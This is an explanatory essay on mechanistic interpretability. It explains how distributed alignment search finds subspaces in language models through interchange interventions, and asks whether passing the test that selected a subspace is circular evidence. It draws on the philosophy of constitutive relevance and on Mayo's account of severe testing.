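# Learned subspace interventions: does passing the test they were trained on show a real part of the mechanism?

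## What makes a piece of a neural network part of a mechanism?

In a learned subspace intervention, researchers use an optimisation procedure to choose part of what a neural network has computed, replace that part, let the network carry on, and see whether its output changes. These experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how networks produce their outputs internally. "Mechanistic" refers to causal mechanisms, a notion philosophers of science have studied at length. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities are responsible for some phenomenon. For example, certain neurons and muscles work together to make a worm back away when touched. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers are looking for explanations that are mechanistic in this sense.

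If so, interpretability researchers, like biologists, need a way to tell the parts of a mechanism from everything else in the system. Much of what is inside a worm has nothing to do with its backing away, and much of what is inside a language model presumably has nothing to do with any one thing the model does. Philosophers have a well-known criterion for identifying the relevant parts, which they took from neuroscientists' practice, and interpretability researchers run much the same experiments as neuroscientists.

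### Replacing part of a hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a series of layers. For a given input, it computes a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, at each layer and token position. Each list is a hidden state. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A direction is a vector of length one in that space. A hidden state's value along a direction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Each neuron is a direction along its own axis, but there are infinitely many other directions, and most of them mix all the neurons of the layer. A subspace is the region that a set of directions spans, which is a line if there is only one direction.

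Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used pairs of inputs such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible" to find out how GPT-2 and Pythia models represent the sentiment of a text. Their main tool was interchange intervention, which is also called activation patching or causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda (2024) list all three names in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and "interchange intervention" is the most descriptive.

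An interchange intervention takes two inputs. The researcher runs the network on the source input, say the favourable review, and stores the hidden states. Then the researcher runs the network on the base input, the unfavourable review, and at one site (a layer and a position) overwrites all or part of the hidden state with its value from the source run. The remaining layers compute as usual. If the model now calls the film good when it would otherwise have called it bad, the overwritten part carried information that the model uses to reach its verdict.

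The simplest version, whole-state patching, replaces the entire hidden state at the site. That shows where the relevant information sits but not much about its form, since everything else the hidden state holds about the word comes along with it. A finer version replaces only the value along one direction *u* and leaves the rest of the base hidden state alone. With *b* for the base hidden state and *s* for the source one, the new hidden state is

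*b* + (*u*·*s* − *u*·*b*) *u*

where the dot stands for the multiply-and-add operation. Take a toy network with two numbers per hidden state, and let *b* = (3, 1), *s* = (1, 5) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The base has the value 2.6 along *u* and the source has 4.6. The difference is 2, so the researcher adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base and gets (4.2, 2.6). Its value along *u* is now 4.6, like the source's, and its value at right angles to *u* is still what it was in the base. For a subspace of several perpendicular directions, the researcher does the same along each.

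Patching a single neuron is the special case in which *u* lies along that neuron's axis, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out.

### Mutual manipulability

The criterion comes from Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Craver calls a part's activity constitutively relevant to a mechanism's behaviour if it helps make up that behaviour. He proposes to establish this with a test of mutual manipulability, which has three conditions. The thing being tested must be a part of the whole whose behaviour one wants to explain, some change to the part's activity must change the behaviour of the whole, and some change to the behaviour of the whole must change the part's activity.

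Requiring that something be a part of the network rules out very little. A neuron is clearly a part. A direction that mixes a thousand neurons is a less obvious one, but the hidden state determines its value, and if it counts as a part, so does every other direction in the same space. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On either view, whether something belongs to the mechanism depends mainly on the two clauses about manipulation.

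Craver drew these from three kinds of neuroscience experiment, two bottom-up and one top-down. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the experiments with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which reverses when something touches its head, and ALML, one of its touch-sensitive neurons. Each kind of experiment has a counterpart for language models.

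| Experiment | On the worm | On a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part | Silence the neuron, then tap the head: the worm fails to reverse | Erase the value along a direction, then run a favourable review: the model no longer predicts praise |
| Excite the part | Pass current into the neuron: the worm reverses | Run an unfavourable review with the value from a favourable one: the model predicts praise |
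| Engage the whole | Tap the head and record: the neuron fires as the worm reverses | Change the adjective in the review and record: the value along the direction changes, and so does the verdict |

Tigges and colleagues did a version of all three. Erasing the sentiment direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Swapping the value along the direction between favourable and unfavourable prompts reversed the model's prediction in most cases. For the recordings, they measured values along the direction in ordinary web text, took words from both extremes, and had GPT-4 label them as positive or negative. The labels agreed with the direction in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on how the team had found the direction, though they checked the labels only cursorily by hand.

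Both kinds of manipulation are needed because either one alone would count things that are not parts of the mechanism. Stopping a person's heart prevents them from completing a word stem in a memory test, but changing the memory task does not change the heartbeat, so Craver counts the heart as a background condition. Blood flow in the brain rises when someone performs a cognitive task, but preventing the rise does not prevent the performance, so Craver counts it as a mere correlate. A language model could easily contain analogues of both. One direction might raise the probability of the word "great" on any input, regardless of the sentiment of the review. Another might track sentiment faithfully even though no later layer uses it.

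The intended strength of the criterion is disputed. Craver and his co-authors insist that it gives only a sufficient condition. On their account, a part is relevant if both manipulations work and irrelevant if both fail, but the question stays open if only one works. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that the book is inconsistent on this point, since it dismisses blood flow because of a single failed manipulation. If the criterion is only sufficient, a candidate direction that changes the output when a researcher sets it, but does not respond to the input, has been neither confirmed nor ruled out.

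### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

A more serious objection concerns changing the whole to see whether the part changes. Craver's test relies on ideal interventions, a concept from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on one thing with respect to a second changes the first and affects the second only through that change. Without this restriction, the experiment can't show that the first thing affects the second, because the second might have changed through some other route.

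Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that no such intervention on a whole is possible with respect to its parts. The behaviour of the whole consists in what the parts do, so nobody can alter it without altering at least one of them. For example, the model's passage from review to verdict is the sequence of computations in its layers, so a researcher who changes that passage also changes some of those computations. The researcher's action causes both changes; the change in the whole does not cause the change in the part. In Baumgartner and Casini's terms, every supposed intervention on the whole is a common cause of the whole and the part, which an ideal intervention must not be. They conclude that Craver's criterion is either absurd or empty, depending on its exact logical form.

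Craver, Glennan and Povich respond by separating three questions that they think the debate had confused: what the term "constitutive relevance" means, what evidence establishes that a part is relevant, and what facts about the world make it relevant. They say Craver offered mutual manipulability as an answer to the question about evidence, but critics read it as a theory of what constitutive relevance is.

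They then redescribe the experiments. When an experimenter taps a worm on the head, the tap is the input that starts the process, the neuron's firing comes next, and the backward movement is the output that ends it. The tap is therefore not an intervention on the worm's reversal. Because the input, the firing and the output are separate events, they can stand in ordinary causal relations without violating Woodward's restriction. In one experiment, the experimenter inhibits the part while supplying the input and finds the output altered. In another, the experimenter stimulates the part and finds the output. In a third, the experimenter supplies the input and finds both the part's activity and the output. They call the resulting criterion matched interlevel experiments, and it omits the parthood clause, which they now regard as unnecessary. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability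 Account of Constitutive Relevance*, defends Craver in a related way. She divides the phenomenon into temporal stages, so that an earlier stage can cause a change in the part and the part can cause a change in a later stage.

"Matched" means that the activity the experimenter produces in the part is of the same kind as the activity the input produces, and in an overlapping range of values. Craver's original version lacked this condition. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, and stimulating the neuron to fire fast enough can poison and kill it. It doesn't follow that brushing can kill the neuron by raising its firing rate, because brushing never raises the rate that high.

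Interpretability researchers have the same worry. Tigges and colleagues also steered a model by adding increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction to its hidden states, and its film reviews became steadily more hostile. They were wary of relying on this result alone because steering can push the hidden state outside anything the model normally computes. An interchange intervention reduces this risk because the value it inserts along the chosen direction comes from a real run on a real input. The full hidden state can still be abnormal, for example when that direction encodes praise but everything else comes from a bad review. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such unusual hidden states among the main risks of patching.

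### Lying on the causal path

According to Craver and his co-authors, a part is relevant to a mechanism because of its causal betweenness. This means that the input contributes to the part's activity, and the part's activity contributes to the output. Experiments provide evidence of this relation, but it holds whether or not anyone tests for it.

The idea fits a neural network unusually well, because a network has a definite input and output, and its layers run in a fixed order between them. *Mechanistic?* (2024) surveys several definitions of the field, and one comes close to the philosophers' formula. It defines the field as explanation by a complete causal pathway from a model's inputs to its outputs, through the representations in between.

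Some relevant parts will still fail the experiments. Craver and his co-authors give the example of the kidneys, each of which can regulate the concentration of the blood without the other, so removing one makes no visible difference. Networks can also have redundant parts. Several circuits may implement the same behaviour, and erasing one direction may do nothing because another takes over. Craver and his co-authors also mention the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns. The rider can't pedal effectively without it, but exciting the bracket doesn't drive the bicycle.

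Baumgartner and Casini are not satisfied with any of this. One of their complaints is that constitution has turned into plain causation. Craver had promised a special, non-causal kind of explanation, and what remains is a search for the causal structure between an input and an output. That matters a good deal for the philosophy of explanation. It matters less for interpretability, where the causal structure between input and output is what most researchers wanted in the first place. Their complaint that the new criterion can never show a part to be irrelevant is harder to shrug off. Someone who has found a candidate direction would like a test that can come out against it. (Their own alternative, the No De-Coupling theory, does define both relevance and irrelevance. Constituents belong to a minimal set of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also acts on at least one member of the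 set, however many further causes one considers. They grant that this can only ever be supported inductively.)

Their most useful argument, for present purposes, is a counterexample. They construct a small system that passes all the matched experiments although no influence ever travels from input to output through the part under test. The system contains that part and a rival part, and it can be in any of three background conditions:

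- In one background the part is on regardless of the input, and the output needs both the part and its rival. Suppressing the part therefore stops the output.
- In another, the output follows the part alone. Switching the part on produces the output.
- In the remaining one, the input does switch the part on, but the output depends only on the rival.

The input does not act on the output through the part in any background. But all three tests will pass, with matching values, if an experimenter happens to run the inhibitory test in the first of these backgrounds, the excitatory test in the second and the recording in the last.

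This can happen in real experiments. In an experiment on a language model, the background is the rest of the prompt and the rest of what the network computes, and both change from one dataset to another. Tigges and colleagues made their recordings in GPT-2 small on web text, while their best-known swapping results came from Pythia-1.4b on film reviews. That suited their aim of showing that a sentiment direction turns up widely, but these were not matched experiments on a single part. Baumgartner and Casini propose holding the background constant, blocking the rival route, and checking whether the input still makes a difference to the output. This can be very hard to do in an animal, but a researcher studying a network can rerun the same prompt as often as needed and hold any other hidden state at any value, so there is little excuse for skipping the check.

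### When the test chooses the part

In the philosophers' examples, the experimenter had identified the part before testing it, an assumption that rarely needs stating. Biologists have mapped every neuron in *C. elegans*, so they could name ALML before anyone put current into it, and the neuron would have been there however the worm responded.

A direction in a hidden state isn't a separate part of the network, so someone has to find it. One way is to average the hidden states of favourable reviews, average those of unfavourable ones, and take the difference. This calculation doesn't use the results of any intervention. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) presented a method that does, distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. In DAS, an optimiser gradually adjusts the direction until swapping the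 value along it changes the output as the researchers' hypothesis predicts.

Tigges and colleagues tried both, along with three other methods, and compared how often a swap reversed Pythia-1.4b's verdict on reviews whose adjectives they had not used to find the directions. At each method's best layer, the rate was 100% for DAS, 81.8% for the difference of averages, and between 72.7% and 86.4% for the other methods that did not train on interventions. It was 0% for a random direction.

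DAS may have the top score because it came closest to the direction the model uses. But it was also the only one of the five methods trained on the interchange test, so we would expect it to score well. Craver's worm example doesn't have this problem, because nobody searched through infinitely many possible neurons for the one that best made the worm reverse. It is therefore unclear what passing the test shows about a part that was selected for passing it.

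## How does distributed alignment search find a subspace?

Geiger and colleagues released distributed alignment search (DAS) in March 2023 because they saw no reason to assume that every variable in a neural network has a few neurons to itself. If it did, a researcher could find the variable without training anything, by swapping neurons one at a time or in small groups and seeing which swap changed the output in the right way. They drew on an idea from the 1980s, that a network can spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. If a network does this, the quantities a researcher wants to find lie along directions that don't line up with any single neuron, and swapping neurons will miss them.

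### A variable spread over two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A is the sum of their values, B is the first value minus the second, and the later layers multiply A by B to get the output. On the base input, the neurons have the values (3, 1), so A is 4, B is 2 and the output is 8. On the source input, they have the values (1, 5), so A is 6, B is −4 and the output is −24.

Someone who thinks the network uses A and B separately should be able to give it the source's A and leave the base's B alone. The output ought then to be 6 × 2 = 12. The only hidden state with a sum of 6 and a difference of 2 is (4, 2), and no exchange of neurons produces it:

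| Copied from the source | New hidden state | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| First neuron | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second neuron | (3, 5) | 8 | −2 | −16 |
| Both neurons | (1, 5) | 6 | −4 | −24 |
| A only | (4, 2) | 6 | 2 | 12 |

To swap A, the researcher has to replace the value along the diagonal, the direction that weights both neurons equally.

Geiger and colleagues use a similar toy network to show how searching only individual neurons can mislead. The network decides whether two inputs are both true. It encodes true as 1 and false as 0, rotates the pair through 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, and answers "true" if the total exceeds 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right. If the base is (false, true), the source is (true, true), and we copy the first neuron's value from the source to the base, the total is only 1.54 and the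 network answers "false". It should answer "true" if that neuron stood for the first input. The network does keep its two inputs apart, but along axes tilted by 20 degrees, and every swap along those axes gives the expected answer. A researcher who tested only the neurons would conclude that the inputs were not kept apart.

A hidden state has too many directions to test them all, and usually too many groups of neurons as well. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing every set of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take about 600 million seconds (19 years). DAS took 502 seconds on the same task because it improves one guess step by step instead of testing every candidate.

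### The training loop

DAS starts from a high-level model, a small program that the network might be implementing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes an example from two-digit addition. The program adds the units, stores whether there is a 1 to carry, and uses the stored value when it adds the tens. Suppose the base input is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source input is 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the program runs on the base input with the source's carry, it outputs 32. The base's normal answer is 42 and the source's is 77, so if the network outputs 32 after the corresponding swap, that is fairly specific evidence that the swap changed its carry and little else.

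Before training, the researcher chooses the program variable to look for, the site to search, and the number of directions *k* in the subspace. Training then repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a base input and a source input, and use the high-level model to work out what the output should be if the variable took its value from the source.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the two hidden states at the site.
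3. Multiply both hidden states by a matrix *R*, which rotates them into a new set of coordinates.
4. In the rotated base state, replace the first *k* coordinates with those of the rotated source state.
5. Rotate the result back, put it into the network in place of the base hidden state, and let the remaining layers run.
6. Compare the network's output with the output that the high-level model gave in the first step.
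7. Adjust *R* slightly so that the two would agree better, and go on to the next pairs.

The adjustment uses gradient descent. The computer calculates how a tiny change to each number in *R* would affect the error, then changes all of them a little in the direction that reduces it. In the two-neuron example, suppose the search starts with a direction 30 degrees from the first neuron's axis. Swapping the value along it gives an output of about 9.2, whereas the high-level model gives 12. At 40 degrees the output is 11.6, and at 45 degrees, the diagonal, it is exactly 12. Each small turn towards the diagonal reduces the error, so gradient descent reaches the diagonal even though nobody built into the search the fact that A is a sum.

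Training changes only *R*, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. Interchange intervention training, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, used the same kind of objective, but it fixed the correspondence between the high-level model and the neurons and trained the network until it behaved like the high-level model. Because DAS doesn't change the network's weights, it can't add computation to the later layers, but it can select among all the directions in the hidden state by their effect on the output.

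*R* must also be an orthogonal matrix, so it turns the axes (and may flip some of them) without stretching anything. Rotating a hidden state and then rotating it back returns exactly the original, so any change in the output must come from the swap made in between. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the rotated network and the original as two equivalent descriptions of one causal system. The 2023 paper already mentions invertible non-linear maps as an alternative to rotations.

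One formula covers the rotation, the swap and the rotation back. Write *h*_b and *h*_s for the base and source hidden states, and let *P* be the matrix whose *k* columns are the chosen directions, each of length one and all perpendicular to each other. The new hidden state is

*h*_b + *PP*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b)

Here *P*ᵀ measures how far the source differs from the base along each chosen direction, and *P* converts those differences back into neuron values. In the two-neuron case, *P* is a single column, (0.71, 0.71), and the source minus the base is (−2, 4). The difference along the diagonal is 1.41, which *P* converts to (1, 1). Adding this to the base, (3, 1), gives (4, 2). With a single direction, this formula is the same as the one for replacing the value along *u*.

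Many later papers, including *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), train *P* directly because the other columns of the rotation don't affect the result. This saves a good deal of computation, because a full rotation of a 512-number hidden state has about 262,000 entries, while a two-dimensional subspace needs only 1,024.

### The loss and the score

In a language model the output is a probability for every possible next token. DAS normally trains on the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair of inputs is

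−log *p*(*y*\*)

where *y*\* is the answer that the high-level model gives after the swap, and *p*(*y*\*) is the probability that the network assigns to it after the corresponding swap. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it is 0.99, the loss is 0.01. Training minimises the total over all pairs. Other losses are possible, and *The Geometry of Metaphor* uses the difference between the model's raw scores for two answers.

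Researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is easier to interpret:

IIA = (pairs on which the network and the high-level model give the same output after the swap) ÷ (all pairs tested)

A pair counts in full towards the IIA once the right answer is the most probable one, but training on the loss keeps raising that answer's probability. An IIA of 100% over every possible pair of inputs would mean that the high-level model describes the network exactly, as far as these swaps go, but in practice researchers test only a sample of pairs. A score means little without a baseline, since on a task with two equally common answers a useless subspace will be right about half the time.

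A high IIA is also weaker evidence when the high-level model specifies less about the computation. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and then used DAS to test how much of the sum had been computed at each layer. High-level models that kept one of the three numbers separate scored well in the first four layers. Those that had already added two of the numbers had only middling scores between layers 5 and 11. A model whose single variable was the complete sum scored 100% at every layer, but that variable is just the final answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial. It requires only a set of directions that carries whatever the output depends on.

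### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues (2024) tried DAS on two tasks that have an obvious solution with two intermediate steps. In the first, hierarchical equality, the input is two pairs of objects, and the network should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. AABB and ABCD are therefore true, and ABCC is false. The team trained a small three-layer network that made no mistakes on objects it had not seen. The natural high-level model computes whether the left pair is equal and whether the right pair is equal, then compares the two results.

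The second task used BERT, a language model from 2018, and a dataset of sentence pairs called Monotonicity NLI. The sentences in a pair differ by one word, and BERT has to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply "The people are not playing instruments". The high-level model has one variable for whether the word in the first sentence implies its replacement in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. BERT again solved the task perfectly before the search began.

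For each task the team also tested two poorer high-level models. As a comparison they took the best learned rotation, replaced it with the nearest arrangement that lines up with the neurons, and scored that. These are the highest scores at any layer and size:

| Task | Variables in the high-level model | DAS | Nearest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | Both equalities | 100% | 73% |
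| Hierarchical equality | Left equality only | 99% | 60% |
| Hierarchical equality | Identity of the first object | 55% | 48% |
| Monotonicity NLI | Word relation and negation | 100% | 51% |
| Monotonicity NLI | Word relation only | 100% | 47% |
| Monotonicity NLI | Identity of one word | 96% | 50% |

The neurons did worse because the learned directions really were mixtures. When the team examined the rotations, they found that most of the axes had turned away from the neurons, so no tidy group of neurons could replace them. A direct search through blocks of adjacent neurons also fell short of DAS on hierarchical equality. Its best scores were 60% for the two-equality model, 64% for the left equality and 54% for the first object. (The paper gives figures for the same search on BERT, but they are identical to those for hierarchical equality in all nine places. One of the two rows is probably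 a copying error.)

The perfect scores come from the pairs used for training, and each is the best of three runs from different random starting points. They also depended on the size of the subspace. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS reached 88% on the two-equality model with one direction for each variable, 97% with two, and 100% with eight. With eight, the two variables together took up the entire hidden state. The perfect score for BERT, at layer 9, needed 256 of the 768 directions for each variable, though 64 were enough for 96%. But DAS could not make every hypothesis fit. The first-object model stayed close to chance on hierarchical equality, and all three models failed at that network's last layer.

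After finding a subspace for one variable, the team fixed it and trained another rotation within it to see whether part of it held something simpler. For the left equality in the small network, they looked for the identity of the first object and got 50% or 51% accuracy, no better than guessing. They concluded that this network represents equality itself and doesn't merely store the two objects to compare later.

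The second search succeeded for BERT. Inside the subspace for "the first word implies the second", Geiger and colleagues found the identity of a word, with a score of 97% or 98%. The subspace had passed the original test perfectly, but they concluded that it did not represent implication. It held two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the original test could not distinguish a subspace that holds the words from one that holds the relation. The subspace does seem to carry information that BERT uses, but the label from the high-level model was wrong.

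### Letting the search choose the size

In DAS, the researcher chooses the size of the subspace. For a hidden state with 1,024 numbers, a thorough search would run DAS once for every size from 1 to 1,024, but in practice researchers try a few sizes and may miss the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the size along with the rotation.

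The difficulty is that gradient descent works with small changes, and a subspace can't have 12.3 dimensions. Boundless DAS gets around this by making the edge of the subspace blurry. After the rotation, each coordinate receives a weight *m* between 0 and 1, and its new value is a blend, (1 − *m*) times the base value plus *m* times the source value. The list of weights is the mask. For coordinate number *i* and an edge at *c*, the weight depends on the factor

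1 / (1 + e^((*i* − *c*)/β))

and a second factor of the same shape marks the other edge. Training adjusts *c*, which need not be a whole number. The temperature β controls the blur, and falls from 50 to 0.1 as training proceeds. With *c* at 100 and β at 50, the factor is 0.55 for coordinate 90 and 0.45 for coordinate 110, so the mask hardly distinguishes them, and the edge can drift either way. With β at 0.1 the factor is practically 1 for coordinate 90 and 0 for coordinate 110. For the final test the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1, which turns the blend back into an ordinary swap.

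Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a chat model with seven billion parameters, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers. They told it to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They had four high-level models of how it might do this, all of which solve the task perfectly, so the answers alone could not decide between them:

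- It checks whether the price is above the lower limit, and leaves the rest to the output step.
- It checks the lower and upper limits separately and then combines the results.
- It computes the midpoint of the range and measures the price's distance from it.
- It stores the range as a single item and passes it to the output step.

Swaps can distinguish between them by creating combinations that neither input contains. Suppose the base question is whether $1.50 lies between $2.50 and $7.50, and the source question is whether $9.50 lies between $3.50 and $8.50. The correct answer to both is no, but the source price is above its lower limit and the base price is below its upper limit. If Alpaca stores the result of the lower-limit check separately, copying that result from the source into the base should make Alpaca answer yes.

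The best scores were 90% for the lower-limit model and 86% for the two-limit model, compared with 70% for the midpoint model and 72% for the stored-range model. Random rotations scored about 50% for the first two models and about 60% for the other two, where yes and no were less evenly balanced. The lower-limit model therefore gained 40 points over a random rotation, and the midpoint model only 10. The good scores clustered in two places, first a little after the price, around layer 10, and later at the last token before the answer. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca performs the checks at the first place and copies the results to the second. The subspace for each variable shrank to between 5% and 10% of the hidden state in successful runs and to nothing in unsuccessful ones.

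These are the highest scores from searches at seven layers and many token positions, with three random starts each, so 90% is somewhat too high as an estimate for any one subspace. The comparison between hypotheses is more reliable, because all four got the same number of searches. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because Alpaca might compute the midpoint and store it in a way that no rotation can isolate. Wu and colleagues accept that a failed search doesn't prove that the structure is missing, but they say an IIA of 100% would show that they had identified a correct causal structure in the model, though perhaps not the only one. They also ran checks on new prompts and on an untrained network before they trusted the Alpaca result.

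### DAS since 2023

DAS has become a standard way to look for a variable in a language model. *MIB* compared it with whole-state patching, individual neurons, principal components (the directions along which hidden states vary most) and sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without any hypothesis about the task. DAS did best at locating variables. It was also the only method that built directions for the particular variable, by training them on the swaps. The others could at most learn which ready-made units to select, so DAS would be expected to do better if the useful directions are rarely ready-made. But, as in the sentiment experiments, DAS was trained to do well on the measure used to score it, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that benchmarks commonly rank these methods by IIA or by the strength of the effect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared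 Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later public competition based on *MIB*, in which the only team to enter the part on locating variables made further gains with non-linear maps.

Much current use of the method is in linguistics. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) studies how models learn to connect a question word such as "what" with the gap it fills later in the sentence, and trains one direction at each layer and token position. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), which studies sentences that block such connections, also searches every layer and position, and repeats each search five times. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looks for single directions across languages. Other papers use larger subspaces or learn the size during the search. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun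 Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to find how models keep track of the right pronoun for a person.

Outside grammar, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests whether models compare measurements using differences between the numbers and differences between the units. *What's in a Name?* (2026) finds one direction per layer in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct that controls how much the model relies on parts of a drug's name to guess what the drug does. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) learns one subspace for the category of the answer and others for the preferred answer within a category. It compares each with five random subspaces of the same size.

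In these studies, gradient descent is often only one of several selection steps. *The Geometry of Metaphor* first uses whole-state patching to pick the token position with the largest effect, then trains a rotation there, and then keeps the layer with the highest IIA. This is a sensible way to search a large network, but it means that researchers have usually chosen the reported subspace from many candidates by its score on the same kind of test they then cite as evidence for it.

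The search can still fail to find a subspace that passes the test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition, in two versions of a model. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, far more than Alpaca's price checks needed. But the swap produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% of new problems in one version and 12.5% in the other, and scores on the data used to choose between runs were just as poor. The test was hard because the model had to generate the exact number the hypothesis predicted, instead of a yes or no. The search also had only 1,024 training pairs, compared with 20,000 for Alpaca, so there may be a carry subspace that it failed to find.

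## Is it circular to judge a subspace by the test that selected it?

Researchers who use DAS rely on interchange interventions both to select a subspace and to argue that it belongs to the mechanism. A critic could object as follows:

1. Passing the test is evidence that a subspace belongs to the mechanism only if a subspace that didn't belong would probably have failed.
2. The search keeps whichever subspace passes.
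3. So a pass by the subspace that the search kept is weak evidence that it belongs to the mechanism.

Passing a test can be good evidence that a subspace is part of the mechanism, even if the same test was used to find it. Someone who tries forty keys in a lock and keeps the one that opens it can be confident it is the right key, because wrong keys hardly ever open locks. They should be less confident if the lock is so worn that one wrong key in ten will turn it, since about four of the forty would then work. A critic therefore has to show that some subspace outside the mechanism would probably pass, and that gradient descent would probably find it. Whether this is true depends on the network, the task and the kind of search.

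### Fitting facts and predicting them

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question since the nineteenth century. They disagree about whether a theory gains more support from predicting facts that weren't used to build it than from fitting facts that were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell gave predictions special weight because a theory could hardly get a surprising result right by chance. Mill replied that such successes impress the "ignorant vulgar". Much later, Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a hypothesis can't support it at all, because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

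Deborah Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, rejects both extremes. Nobody objects to measuring a table with a ruler and then citing the reading as evidence of the table's length, although the claim came from that reading. Similarly, if a teacher averages a class's exam scores, the reported average will fit the scores whatever they are, but it would not fit them if it were false. Giere has to show that the fit would have occurred even if the hypothesis were false, but he shows only that some fit would have occurred whatever the data were.

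Under Mayo's standard, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Suppose astronomers test whether the sun bends starlight by more than 0.87 arcseconds, and their measurement is two standard deviations above that figure. If the true value were 0.87, they would get a result that high only about 3% of the time, so the claim passes with a severity of about 97%. The critic's opening premise applies this standard to subspaces.

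DAS doesn't guarantee a fit. Searches for the first object's identity and for the carry in four-digit addition both failed, so the method is less certain to find a fit than Giere's argument requires. But we need to know how often it would succeed on a network that lacks the part, and its failures are only indirect evidence about this. When a search fails, we rarely know whether the part was absent or the optimiser failed to find it.

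Some statisticians deny that a search can make any difference to the evidence, because the data and the hypothesis stay the same whatever the experimenter intended, and intentions are "locked up in his head", as Leonard Savage put it. Mayo answers that a selection procedure is as objective a feature of a test as its sample size. This is easy to accept for DAS, because the procedure is a computer program, and anyone can run it on a network that couldn't contain the part and count how often it succeeds. Without such a count, a DAS result may be what Mayo (2025) calls a biasing selection effect, which includes choosing a hypothesis in a way that makes the test too easy or makes it impossible to assess whether the test was severe.

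### How much difference does searching make?

Suppose a useless direction has an even chance of producing the predicted answer on any pair of inputs. Its chance of getting ten pairs right is 1 in 1,024, so a perfect score would be impressive for a direction picked in advance. But someone who tries 1,000 unrelated useless directions has a 62% chance of finding at least one with a perfect score, and with 5,000 the chance is over 99%. Mayo would say that the nominal error rate, which ignores the search, is still 1 in 1,024, while the actual rate is far higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a real study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, a few strong correlations were likely to appear by chance.

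Simple luck stops mattering as the number of pairs grows. A useless direction has less than one chance in 10³⁰ of getting 100 pairs right, and no search could try enough unrelated directions to make a lucky success likely. But gradient descent uses its errors on the training pairs to adjust each guess, so the directions it tries are related, and its chance of finding a useless one that passes is much harder to calculate.

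Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed that selecting from many candidates can badly mislead. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scans to select the voxels (small cubes of tissue) whose activity differed between any two conditions. Then they split the scans in half and used one half to learn how to predict, from the other half, what kind of object the person was seeing and which judgement they were making. Both predictions were more than 90% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. When they replaced the scans with random numbers, the same analysis gave equivalent results.

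When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels without using the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object only fell to about 75%. The original analysis had given the two similar scores, though only the kind of object was still detectable after the correction. They had split the scans into training and test halves in the original analysis too, but the split didn't help because they had selected the voxels using both halves. They also found at least one analysis with this general fault in 57 of the 134 brain-scanning papers published in five leading journals in 2008, though they didn't think all 57 were wrong in their main claims.

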